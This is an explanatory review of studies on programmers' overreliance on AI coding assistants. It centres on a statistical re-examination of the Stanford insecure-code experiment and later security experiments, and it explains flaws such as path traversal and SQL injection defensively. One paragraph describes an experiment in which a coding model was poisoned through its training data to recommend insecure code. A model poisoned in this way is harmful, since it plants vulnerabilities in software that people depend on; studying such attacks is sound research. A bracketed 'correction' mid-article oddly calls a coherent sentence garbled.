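# Overreliance on AI assistants in programming and code review: what the studies show

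## What counts as overreliance when a programmer uses an AI assistant?

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output, which in programming is mostly code, when a check would have exposed the error. An *AI assistant* is a language model that suggests or writes code while a person programs, and a *coding agent* is an AI system that carries out a whole programming task, including editing files and running commands. Overreliance on either can put faulty or insecure code into software that people depend on. It also matters for the oversight of AI, because the people who train and supervise models judge model-written code too, sometimes while reading comments from a second model, called an *AI critic*.

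### From writing code to checking it

Most software teams do not let one person change shared code alone. A programmer who wants to make a change opens a *pull request*, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge code from one branch (a separate line of work) into another. Colleagues comment on the changed lines and ask for revisions, automated tests run, and someone merges the change once it has passed the required checks and reviews. *Code review* is the step in which someone other than the author inspects the change.

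*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces formal code review to 1976, when Fagan described inspections with assigned roles and a meeting, and reported that they could catch up to 80% of errors before testing. Later research found that reviewers spotted most defects while preparing alone, before the meeting. Open-source projects reviewed changes by email, and GitHub's launch in 2008 made the pull request the common form of review. Reviewers today look for defects, share knowledge and establish who is accountable for the code.

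The kind of defect that matters most in the experiments on AI assistance is the *vulnerability*. *Software Vulnerability*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as a flaw in code that an attacker could exploit. A program can do everything its users ask and still contain a vulnerability, so anyone who checks only that the program works can easily miss it.

AI has made patches easy to produce, but reviewers' attention is still scarce, according to Rahman, Alam and colleagues' *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, though engineers still have to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied the work records of 718 firms and found that with coding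 agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and output rose by less than individual productivity did. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, according to Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026), but a company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Agents also ask permission to take actions, such as running a command or reading a file, whose effects may never show up in the code. Among respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61%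 often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

In the survey behind *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25% of 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99.1% had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Neither figure is a rate of overreliance. A programmer who doesn't read every line may still be accepting correct code. The 99.1% includes anyone who has ever missed such a bug, and nearly every programmer who has worked with other people's code for long has probably missed one.

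### The four outcomes

To measure overreliance, a researcher needs to know whether each piece of AI output was right and whether the person accepted it. In a hypothetical example, an assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong, and a few minutes of checking would expose any of the wrong ones. The programmer accepts 65 of the right suggestions and 21 of the wrong ones.

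| | Programmer accepts | Programmer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion is right** | 65 (correct acceptance) | 5 (underreliance) | 70 |
| **Suggestion is wrong** | 21 (overreliance) | 9 (correct rejection) | 30 |
| **Total** | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The acceptance rate is 86%. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the programmer accepted, 21 out of 30, or 70%. *Underreliance* is rejecting or ignoring correct output, which happened with 5 of the 70 correct suggestions, or about 7%.

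The 86% acceptance rate doesn't determine either error rate. If the assistant had been right 86 times out of 100 and the programmer had accepted exactly those suggestions, both error rates would be zero. With the original 70 right and 30 wrong suggestions, the programmer could also have reached 86% by accepting 56 of the right ones and all 30 of the wrong ones, which would be an overreliance rate of 100%.

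Studies often report acceptance rates because a tool can log them without anyone judging the code. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) reports that developers accepted 27% of the completions they saw from GitHub Copilot, an early and widely used assistant. This low rate doesn't prove that developers were careful, because the completions they accepted could include most of the mistakes. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), on an assistant at Meta, treats the acceptance rate as a good measure of how much people use a product but warns that a high rate need not mean higher productivity. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) adds that raw acceptance rates reveal little about quality or stability. Measuring an overreliance rate requires someone who knows which outputs are wrong, so many experimenters put *injected defects* into the code themselves.

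Overreliance in this sense is a behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from trust, which is a state of mind, and gives the example of a programmer who accepts code with vulnerabilities despite having the expertise to act differently. Someone can distrust an assistant and still take its code to meet a deadline, so questionnaires about trust cannot replace the four counts.

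Studies differ on whether accepting wrong advice counts as overreliance when the person would have been wrong anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, most of them with laypeople. Ten used what they call the traditional view, in which accepting any wrong advice is overreliance. Another ten used a stricter definition, in which the person answers before and after seeing the advice, and accepting wrong advice counts only if the first answer was right. A programmer who accepts a bug they would have written unaided is therefore overrelying only under the traditional view.

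The strict scheme also changes what the percentages mean. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where teams answered questions with AI help, wrong advice misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and they missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from right advice. Underreliance was the more common error. The 1.7% cannot be compared with the 70% in the example because the two figures have different denominators. The strict scheme is also hard to apply to programming, where people usually see the suggestion before they have written anything. Asking whether a check would have revealed the error keeps some of the strictness and does not require a first draft.

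A harder objection is that accepting a wrong output can be sensible. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should follow the AI, but on the rare occasion when it errs, the four-outcome table still counts the result as a failure. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance and prefer a *strategy-graded* standard, which judges reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. I think their argument is strong where errors are rare and checking is slow, but much weaker for the programmer in the example, who faces 30 errors in 100 and could find each in minutes.

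[Correction to the paragraph above: its second-to-last sentence is garbled and should read "The objection has force where errors are rare and checks expensive." The section continues here.]

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two failings that the table mixes. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when the two disagree:

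Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

By their definition, a person overrelies when they accept the AI's suggestions more often than a rational decision-maker would with the same information. Any further loss, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. A second programmer might accept 49 of the 70 right suggestions and 21 of the 30 wrong ones. The total is 70, the same number a perfect judge would accept, but this programmer accepts right and wrong code at the same 70% rate, which is no better than choosing at random. They need a better way to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Being more suspicious would not help, because they would reject good suggestions at the same rate as bad ones.

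*Calibration* is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. The first programmer accepted 86 suggestions, of which 65 (76%) were right. If the programmer felt 95% sure of each, they would be overconfident. If they felt about 76% sure, they would be well calibrated but would still have let through 21 of the 30 errors.

### Three comparisons

Much of the confusion about overreliance comes from experiments that compare different things. The most familiar design compares people who have an assistant with people who don't, as in the Stanford experiment in which the assisted group wrote less secure code. This design shows whether the assistant helped or harmed, but it does not by itself show whether people relied on it too much.

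Suppose the first programmer writes a replacement for each of the 14 rejected suggestions. If the programmer's own code is right 60% of the time, about 8 replacements are right, which brings the total to 73 right answers out of 100, compared with 60 without the assistant. If the programmer's own code is right 80% of the time, the total is 76, compared with 80 without the assistant. The assistant helped in the first case and did harm in the second, although the overreliance rate was 70% in both. Assisted code can also be worse for reasons other than overreliance. The programmer may have made the mistake while adapting a sound suggestion, or may have lacked the knowledge to find the flaw. To establish overreliance, researchers have to trace the fault to the AI's output and show that the programmer could have caught it.

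*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, covering many kinds of task, and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53).

A more demanding comparison sets the human-AI pair against whichever of the two does better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the pair did worse on average (g = −0.35) across the 171 effect sizes that allowed this comparison. Their earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found a smaller deficit of −0.23. The results vary a great deal between experiments, few of which concern code. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI on work that people struggle to check), notes that the 2024 review's deficit did not appear among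 the studies from 2022–23 alone. The newer and larger analysis makes it harder to attribute the deficit to older systems.

When a human-AI pair does worse than the AI alone, the person must have changed more right outputs to wrong ones than wrong outputs to right ones. That points to underreliance, so the deficit does not measure overreliance either. Guo and colleagues observe that researchers who break such results down nevertheless find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice. Both findings can be true, because accepted errors may make up most of a pair's mistakes even though the AI alone would have made them too.

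The remaining comparison is between people's confidence and the quality of the code they hand over. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the visible checks. The instructions warned participants that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants resolved the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

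Confidence was a poor warning sign. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 out of 5 when participants had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. The time they spent differed far more, at 10.8 and 5.8 minutes respectively. The confidence ratings are not probabilities, so they do not measure calibration in the strict sense. The experiment also comes close to measuring overreliance directly, because the researchers knew where the defects were and some participants found them. On one task, however, only 8% did, and it is debatable how many of the others could have. Because everyone had the agent, the experiment cannot show whether people without one would have written safer code or felt less sure of it.

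## What did the Stanford experiment on insecure code find?

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment at Stanford University that compared people who had an AI assistant with people who worked without one. They concluded that people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. They posted the paper in November 2022 and last revised it in December 2023, changing some of the numbers. The figures below come from the revised version, except where the difference matters.

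Of the 47 people whose work the team analyzed, 66% were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% were professionals. The team randomly assigned 33 of them to a group with an AI assistant and 14 to a control group without one. They made the groups uneven to get more data on how people use an assistant. All participants could search the web, had up to two hours, and knew that the problems were about security.

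The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on public code. Participants typed prompts into a side panel and could copy the model's output into their editor. They worked on six short problems, but the team dropped one because its wording was too vague. Raters graded the answers to the other five for correctness and, separately, for security.

### Results task by task

| Task | Fully secure: assisted | Fully secure: control | Insecure: assisted | Insecure: control |
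|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files in one directory only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 7% or 21% |
| Turn an integer into text (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

The remaining answers were partly secure or impossible to grade. The *p-values* below are the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistant had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

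The difference was clearest in the encryption task, where 17 of 33 assisted participants wrote insecure code, compared with 2 of 14 controls (p = 0.017). Perry and colleagues also found that the assisted group was more likely to use trivial ciphers, such as swapping each letter for another (p = 0.018). Some participants chose a sound cipher but lost part of its protection. For example, one used code from the assistant with an encryption mode that also produces an authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect tampering. The code never returned the tag, and the participant assumed that nobody needed it.

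On the signing task, one of the 33 people in the assisted group (3%) wrote fully secure code, against three of the 14 controls (21%, p = 0.039). This type of signature depends on a secret number for each message, and an attacker who can predict that number can work out the signing key. The assistant often chose libraries whose own documentation warns that they are insecure. One participant fixed a missing import in the assistant's code, tested it, and submitted it with the security flaw still in it. But raters marked weak randomness as the only flaw about as often without the assistant (9 of 14 answers) as with it (20 of 33). They could not grade 12 of the 33 assisted answers, for instance because the code did not run, against 2 of the 14 control answers.

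The file task shows how code can work and still be unsafe. Participants had to write a function that opens the file at a given path but refuses anything outside the directory `/safedir`. One participant asked the assistant to add this restriction to a function the assistant had already written. The new version refused any path that did not start with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it.

That function opens `/safedir/notes.txt` and refuses `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts on a Unix machine. But if an attacker supplies `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, the path passes the check because it starts with "/safedir". The two dots mean "go up one level", out of `/safedir`, so the operating system opens `/etc/passwd`. MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, describes the same mistake with a directory called `/safe_dir/`. A symbolic link, which is a file that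 points to another location, also defeats the check. If `/safedir/report` is a link to `/etc/passwd`, the path doesn't look suspicious. The remedy is to canonicalize the path, which means working out the real location behind any dots and links, before checking whether that location is inside the permitted directory.

Four of the 33 assisted participants (12%) and four of the 14 controls (29%) handled both tricks. The revised paper gives no p-value for this gap, but the test the team used elsewhere puts it at about 0.17. It does report that assisted participants were more likely to mishandle symbolic links (p = 0.019). Two of the four secure answers in the assisted group, and one of the four in the control group, did not open the files they were supposed to open. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, recommend testing whether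 code works before judging its security, so that answers that are secure but do not work are not counted.

The database task tests for SQL injection. A program is vulnerable to this when it pastes the user's text into a database command, because an attacker can then type text that the database will run as a command. The assistant often wrote such code. According to Perry and colleagues, 36% of the assisted group had the flaw, compared with 7% of the controls (one person out of 14), a difference with p = 0.041.

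However, their results table has three such people in the control group (21%), and the control answers add up to 14 only if three is correct. The table in an earlier version of the paper had nine secure control answers and one insecure one, whereas the revised table has seven and three. Perhaps the team regraded two answers and forgot to update the text. The difference matters because p rises from 0.041 to about 0.32 with three people instead of one.

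The results in C were mixed. The assisted group had slightly more fully secure answers and slightly fewer insecure ones, but introduced more integer overflows. An integer overflow happens when a number is too big for the space the program has for it. A standard signed integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so multiplying the lowest value by −1 to remove the minus sign gives a number that doesn't fit. The assistant often answered in JavaScript or Go when people wanted C, and nobody copied its output directly on this task.

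### Confidence and trust

Participants also rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I think I solved this task securely". The assisted group gave higher average ratings than the controls on all five tasks, including the C task, where nobody had pasted in the assistant's code. On the encryption task, assisted participants with insecure answers gave an average rating of 3.5, while the only two controls with insecure answers averaged 2.0.

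The assisted group also rated their trust in the AI to produce secure code. On every task, people with insecure answers trusted it more than people with secure answers did. Those with insecure answers gave average ratings of 4.0 on the file task and 3.53 on the signing task, compared with 1.5 and 1.0 for those with secure answers. The lower averages again come from very few people, four on the file task and one on the signing task. The consistent direction across all five tasks is stronger evidence than any one of these averages, although the same 33 people supplied all the ratings. Perry and colleagues report no significance tests for either set of ratings. In a later experiment with GitHub Copilot, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers almost the same question about security and found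 that the assistant had no significant effect on their answers.

### Copying, editing and prompting

The software in the Stanford experiment logged every prompt and every time a participant copied the assistant's output. On the database task, participants with security experience copied 7% of the outputs they received, compared with 25% for those without it. On the encryption task, the figures were 9% and 22%. The two groups hardly differed on the signing and file tasks.

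Because counting copies misses people who retyped or adapted the assistant's code, the team also measured how much each final answer differed from the closest AI output. They found that 87% of the secure answers contained significant edits. Insecure answers ranged from near copies to heavy rewrites, so many people changed the assistant's code without making it safe.

Only 1% of prompts mentioned security, even though the researchers had introduced the problems as security-related. Participants accepted output from 43% of their long prompts but only 16% of their short ones, and they were more likely to use the result when the prompt contained code. Some repeatedly gave the assistant's last answer back to it as the next prompt. One participant kept doing this with the signing library that the assistant had suggested. Reusing answers this way was much less common among the prompts that led to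 secure answers.

The interface also let people change the *temperature*, a setting that controls how varied the model's output is. On the encryption task, 70% of those who left it alone wrote insecure code, compared with 20% of those who changed it. On the file task, the figures were 81% and 50%. More varied output may have been safer, but Perry and colleagues point out that people who adjust settings may simply be more comfortable with programming tools.

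The assistant may also have done harm by keeping people away from better sources. In lecture slides about the experiment, Perry and colleagues say that control participants visited the libraries' documentation, while assisted participants relied on the AI instead. People either already knew the safe way to canonicalize a path or came across it while searching the web.

### Testing the headline

Stanford's electrical engineering department publicized the result in January 2023 under a headline about AI and buggier code. The security expert Bruce Schneier reposted the abstract in *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure*. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) repeats the finding that assisted developers wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it secure. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes the assisted code as less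 secure across six tasks, but the Stanford team analyzed only five and found no clear harm on one of them.

The paper's regression is less conclusive than its abstract. Perry and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a secure answer changed with access to the assistant, having taken a security class, being a student, and years of programming experience. A negative coefficient for access means that the assistant lowered the odds.

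| Task | Coefficient for the assistant | p | Threshold after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | −2.14 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Signing | −2.02 | 0.166 | 0.02 |
| Files in one directory | −0.54 | 0.562 | 0.05 |
| Database | −0.88 | 0.279 | 0.04 |
| C | +0.97 | 0.254 | 0.03 |
| All tasks together | −0.63 | 0.056 | none |

Running five tests makes it more likely that at least one effect looks significant by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction accounts for this by ranking the p-values and setting the strictest threshold for the smallest one (0.05 divided by 5), with looser thresholds for the rest. None of the five effects is significant after the correction. The encryption effect comes closest, with a p-value of 0.018 against a threshold of 0.01.

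The pooled estimate just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Its coefficient of −0.63 means that the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.28 to 1.02 times the odds without it. Most of that range indicates harm, but it includes no effect. The pooled row also uses several answers from each person, which tend to be alike, so the real uncertainty is larger unless the model allowed for this. Not having taken a security class had almost the same estimated effect as having the assistant (−0.65, p = 0.049).

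The regression, however, is cruder than the task-by-task comparisons because it sorts every answer into secure or insecure, and on the encryption and file tasks it counts partly secure answers as secure. Perry and colleagues say their main results come from separate tests of particular categories, such as the share of insecure encryption answers.

But those tests are also fragile, because the team used a chi-squared test, which is unreliable when the expected counts are very small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives p-values of about 0.07 for the signing result and about 0.07 for the database result, even with the more favorable count of one control. Only the encryption result stays below 0.05, at about 0.02 before any correction for the number of comparisons. The earlier version of the paper used a third test and reported p = 0.1 for the signing task, with almost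 the same percentages.

The main problem is that the control group had only 14 people, so each one accounts for 7 percentage points. If two controls instead of three had written secure signing code, the reported p-value of 0.039 would have been about 0.15. The groups were well matched on security training, which 10 of the 33 assisted participants and 4 of the 14 controls had taken. They were less well matched on work experience, since six of the seven professionals were in the assisted group.

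Srivastava, presenting the study at a 2023 workshop, called the assisted group's code "less secure" and left out the word "significantly". That wording is closer to what the data support. The assistant probably made code less secure on the encryption task. The assisted group's code was also less secure on the signing, file and database tasks, but with only 14 people in the control group, those differences could easily be due to chance.

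It is also unclear how far the results apply to other people and newer tools. Most of the participants were students, and Perry and colleagues note that professional developers may know more about security and have stronger reasons to test their code. The model dates from 2022 and could not reliably stick to the requested programming language, so its error rates can't be used to estimate those of current assistants. Among newer experiments, Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on security. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), which tested Google's Gemini with 159 developers, also found no significant effect.

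### Did trust cause the insecure code?

Because the team assigned the assistant at random, inexperience can explain the difference between the two groups only if chance put more inexperienced people in one of them. Inexperience could more easily explain the link between trust and insecure code, because that link comes from comparing people within the assisted group, and the team didn't randomly assign how much they trusted the AI.

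Inexperience could easily have produced both. A student who has never heard of symbolic links has no reason to doubt the assistant's path check and wouldn't know how to fix it. One participant, who admitted to being very weak at JavaScript, "trusted the machine to know more than I did". People with security experience copied less, at least on the encryption and database tasks, which fits this explanation.

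Checking the code could also have caused the distrust, because participants rated their trust after they had done the work. Someone who noticed a flaw in the assistant's code would have fixed it and then reported low trust. If either explanation is right, telling programmers to trust AI less would do little to make their code more secure, because they would still not know what to look for.

It is even harder to say how much of this was overreliance, but there is good evidence that many of the errors came from the AI. Two of the researchers watched the screen recordings and noted where each mistake came from. In the assisted group, 73% mishandled symbolic links with the AI contributing to the mistake, and another 15% made the same mistake without its help.

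Whether participants could have caught the errors depends on the task. When the assistant chose a signing library whose documentation included a warning against it, a few minutes of reading would have exposed the problem, so accepting the code was overreliance. It is less clear whether participants could have caught the errors in the path check. Ten of the 14 controls, who had the web but no AI, also failed to write a fully secure version, so many of the assisted participants might not have found the flaw even if they had looked.

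## Have other security experiments found the same?

Most other experiments have not shown what the Stanford team found. Four compared programmers with and without an ordinary AI assistant, and none showed that the assisted code was significantly less secure. A fifth did find harm, but it tested a deliberately unsafe assistant. Much of the code in these experiments was insecure with or without AI, though, and many of the people who wrote it did not notice.

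### The early experiments

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) appeared three months before the Stanford paper. The researchers asked students to finish a shopping-list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand and small mistakes can become serious vulnerabilities. They randomly divided 105 volunteers into two groups, and 29 people from each handed in code. One group had an assistant, based on OpenAI's code-cushman-001, that suggested the next few lines as they typed. Everyone had two weeks to write 11 functions. Three of the researchers then checked the submissions for security flaws without knowing who had used AI.

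In Sandoval and colleagues' experiment, the assisted group had fewer severe flaws per line of code than the controls, by as much as 22% in functions that passed the basic tests. To see whether they could rule out serious harm, the researchers used a *non-inferiority test*, which in medicine checks that a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable limit. They set the limit in advance at 10% more severe flaws per line, and acknowledged that software security has no agreed figure. They could rule out a larger increase for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). Mousavi and colleagues summarize the result as an increase of less than 10% in critical flaws, but the 10% was the limit the researchers chose, not an increase they measured.

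However, the assisted group averaged 2.21 severe flaws per function, slightly more than the control group's 2.09. It also produced more functions that compiled, 204 compared with 139, so it handed in 451 severe flaws in total, compared with the control group's 290. Programmers who work faster can add more vulnerabilities to a codebase even if each line they write is no worse.

Sandoval and colleagues also traced 564 flaws in the assisted group's code to their source. Participants had typed 63% of the flaws themselves, and nearly all the rest came from suggestions, either unchanged or edited. Since participants had typed about 60% of the code, the suggestions were roughly as faulty as the code they wrote themselves.

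One common mistake was to store only the memory address of a list item's name instead of copying the text. If another part of the program later frees that memory, the list will point to whatever is stored there next, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Of the 24 assisted students with this flaw, 17 first saw it in one of the assistant's suggestions. The other seven wrote it themselves, and the assistant later suggested it to five of them. One student received 69 suggestions containing the flaw, accepted five, and had it in four places in the final file.

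Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, gave 25 people, mostly graduate students, two problems in C. Each person solved one with GitHub Copilot and the other without it. On the harder problem, processing a file of transactions, the median security score was 54 out of 100 with Copilot and 42 without. That gap amounts to one and a half of the 12 flaws the researchers looked for, and with so few people it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). Later papers nevertheless cite the experiment as showing that Copilot improved security on this problem. On the easier problem, a sign-in function, the medians were identical. Among the 17 people who got both programs working, eight wrote more secure code with Copilot and nine without it.

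Asare and colleagues suggest that people who struggled with the harder problem stopped thinking about security and just wanted something that worked, while the quality of Copilot's suggestions stayed the same. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers couldn't test it because they couldn't tell which flaws came from Copilot.

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied a different danger, in which an attacker *poisons* a model by planting insecure examples in its training data so that it recommends unsafe code. According to Jost and colleagues' summary, the team surveyed 238 developers and then ran a lab experiment with 30 professionals, in which people with a poisoned tool were more likely to write insecure code. So professionals accept bad code when a tool offers enough of it. An ordinary assistant may do little harm on average simply because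 its suggestions are about as good as the code people would have written themselves.

### Gemini and 159 freelancers

Jost and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They hired freelance developers and assigned them to work with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version. Their analysis included 53 people in each group. The developers completed a small Python web application in which users register, log in, and add or delete links to their websites. The researchers asked participants to pay attention to security but didn't tell them in the instructions that the study compared AI tools.

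The researchers gave each working solution one point for each of five flaws it avoided. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and they leaned in favor of AI. The share of working solutions with each flaw was:

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
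| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's text runs as code in another user's browser) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of user input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery (another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request) | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Gemini seems to have helped with passwords. Fisher's exact test on the two Gemini groups combined gives a p-value of about 0.01, before any correction for testing five flaws. One participant said that the code in Gemini's first answers stored passwords as plain text, so people did not get safe code automatically. Another had misremembered how to pass values safely to a database, and Gemini suggested the correct form. Almost nobody in any group prevented request forgery, and only four people mentioned trying.

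#### What the power calculation can rule out

A study's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Jost and colleagues calculated that they needed 159 people for an 80% chance of detecting a "medium" effect. With scores as spread out as theirs, a medium effect is a gap of roughly 0.6 points out of 5 between the best and worst groups, assuming the third group falls halfway between them.

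But they scored only the 138 solutions that worked, which lowers the chance to about 75%. The gap they observed was also smaller, at 0.45 points. If the true gap were that size, an experiment like this one would miss it about half the time. Finding no significant difference therefore doesn't rule out that Gemini makes code somewhat more secure.

A large loss of security from using Gemini is unlikely, at least on this task. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 0.15 points worse than no AI to 0.67 points better for free Gemini, and from no difference to about 0.9 points better for paid Gemini.

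The loss of some participants from the analysis could have distorted these figures a little. The team excluded 30 of the 189 people who finished, because they had used the wrong AI tools or had not used Gemini when they were supposed to. Fewer participants also produced working solutions with free Gemini (41 of 53) than with paid Gemini (50 of 53).

#### Experience

Programming experience was the only factor clearly associated with more secure code. About five more years of experience raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 23% according to the paper's regression table, although its text says 43%. Years of experience explained only about 4% of the variation in scores.

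Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini cannot fully replace experience. Their model didn't test this directly, because it estimated separate effects for Gemini and experience but not whether Gemini helped beginners more. The averages by security background suggest that it might have. Among people with no security experience, the average was 1.80 without AI and 2.68 with paid Gemini. Among those with some experience, it was 1.81 without AI and 2.00 with paid Gemini. Each subgroup had 19 to 31 people, so the pattern may not be real.

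### Copilot and security libraries

Mousavi and colleagues recruited 44 professional developers and gave each two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to connect a desktop program to Gmail through OAuth, a system that lets a program read someone's data without learning their password. The researchers told participants that their code would be judged on both correctness and security.

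On the OAuth task, 20 of 22 people with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. The average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without. Everyone completed the encrypted connection, in 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without.

But nobody wrote a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot. For the encrypted connection, 18 of the 22 people with Copilot and 19 of the 22 without it chose an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify one. Nobody checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker with a certificate for some other site could have posed as the server. On the OAuth task, every solution lacked both the random value that ties Google's reply to the user's session and a standard proof that the program collecting the authorization is the one that asked for it.

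Under this strict standard, a single flaw was enough to fail. This limits what the comparison can show, because Copilot cannot make a mistake more common if everyone without it already makes that mistake.

#### Asking the assistant to check

Only seven people mentioned security in their prompts, and five of them had copied the wording of the task. One of the other two asked Copilot to review the finished OAuth code, received several recommendations, and stopped without applying them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's first answer still had all three flaws that the researchers found in the connection task, including one that made the program trust any certificate. When the participant asked Copilot to double-check, it fixed the certificate flaw.

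After the experiment, Mousavi and colleagues added one more prompt to each of the 38 chats they still had, asking Copilot to review the code and "improve it based on security best practices". On the connection task, Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 insecure protocol versions and the only case where the code trusted every certificate. It added the missing name check in 42% of cases and recommended one in 45% of the rest. On the OAuth task, it gave advice about storing secrets but never mentioned the missing session value or proof.

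This helps to separate overreliance from lack of knowledge. Participants could have found most of the protocol errors with one more prompt, so accepting them from Copilot was overreliance. The missing OAuth protections are harder to classify, because asking Copilot for a review would not have revealed them. People without Copilot made the same mistakes just as often, so many of the assisted participants would probably have made them anyway. Those mistakes would not count as overreliance under the stricter definition, which includes only cases where the person would otherwise have been right.

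### Why the results differ

Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found reports of both better and worse code, including in security. The controlled experiments on security differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Participants | Assistant | Task | Security with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students; 33 with AI, 14 without | codex-davinci-002 | Five short problems in Python, JavaScript and C | Worse on encryption, unclear on the rest |
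| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students; 29 with AI, 29 without | code-cushman-001 | Shopping list in C | No clear difference |
| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly graduate students; each worked both ways | GitHub Copilot | Sign-in and transactions in C | No significant difference |
| Oh and colleagues | 30 professionals | Deliberately poisoned tool | Programming in a lab | Worse |
| Jost and colleagues | 159, mostly freelance and company developers; three groups of 53 | Gemini, free and paid | Web application in Python | No significant difference, leaning better |
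| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals; each worked both ways | GitHub Copilot with GPT-4o | Encrypted connection and OAuth in Java | No significant difference; nothing fully secure |

Sandoval and colleagues also recruited students but found no clear harm, so the Stanford study's use of students does not explain much of the difference in results. Their assistant came from the same family of OpenAI models as Stanford's and was no more advanced, so the model's age isn't enough to explain the difference either.

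The task probably matters more. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their own C problem, so the three experiments that used C agree. The clearest harm in their study was in encryption, while Gemini seems to have helped people store passwords. Both tasks involve cryptography, but storing passwords is a routine job with standard solutions, and Gemini is a newer model. These experiments cannot show whether the task or the model made the difference.

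The results also depend on how well people do without AI. Only 14% of the Stanford control group wrote insecure encryption code, so an assistant could raise that rate a lot. In the Gemini experiment, 96% of the people without AI left their application open to request forgery, so AI could hardly have made that much worse.

Three of the teams also counted only code that worked or nearly worked. Far more people completed the OAuth task with Copilot than without it. If the extra people were weaker programmers, the comparison included code from programmers like them only when they had Copilot, which would make the assisted group's code look less secure than it should.

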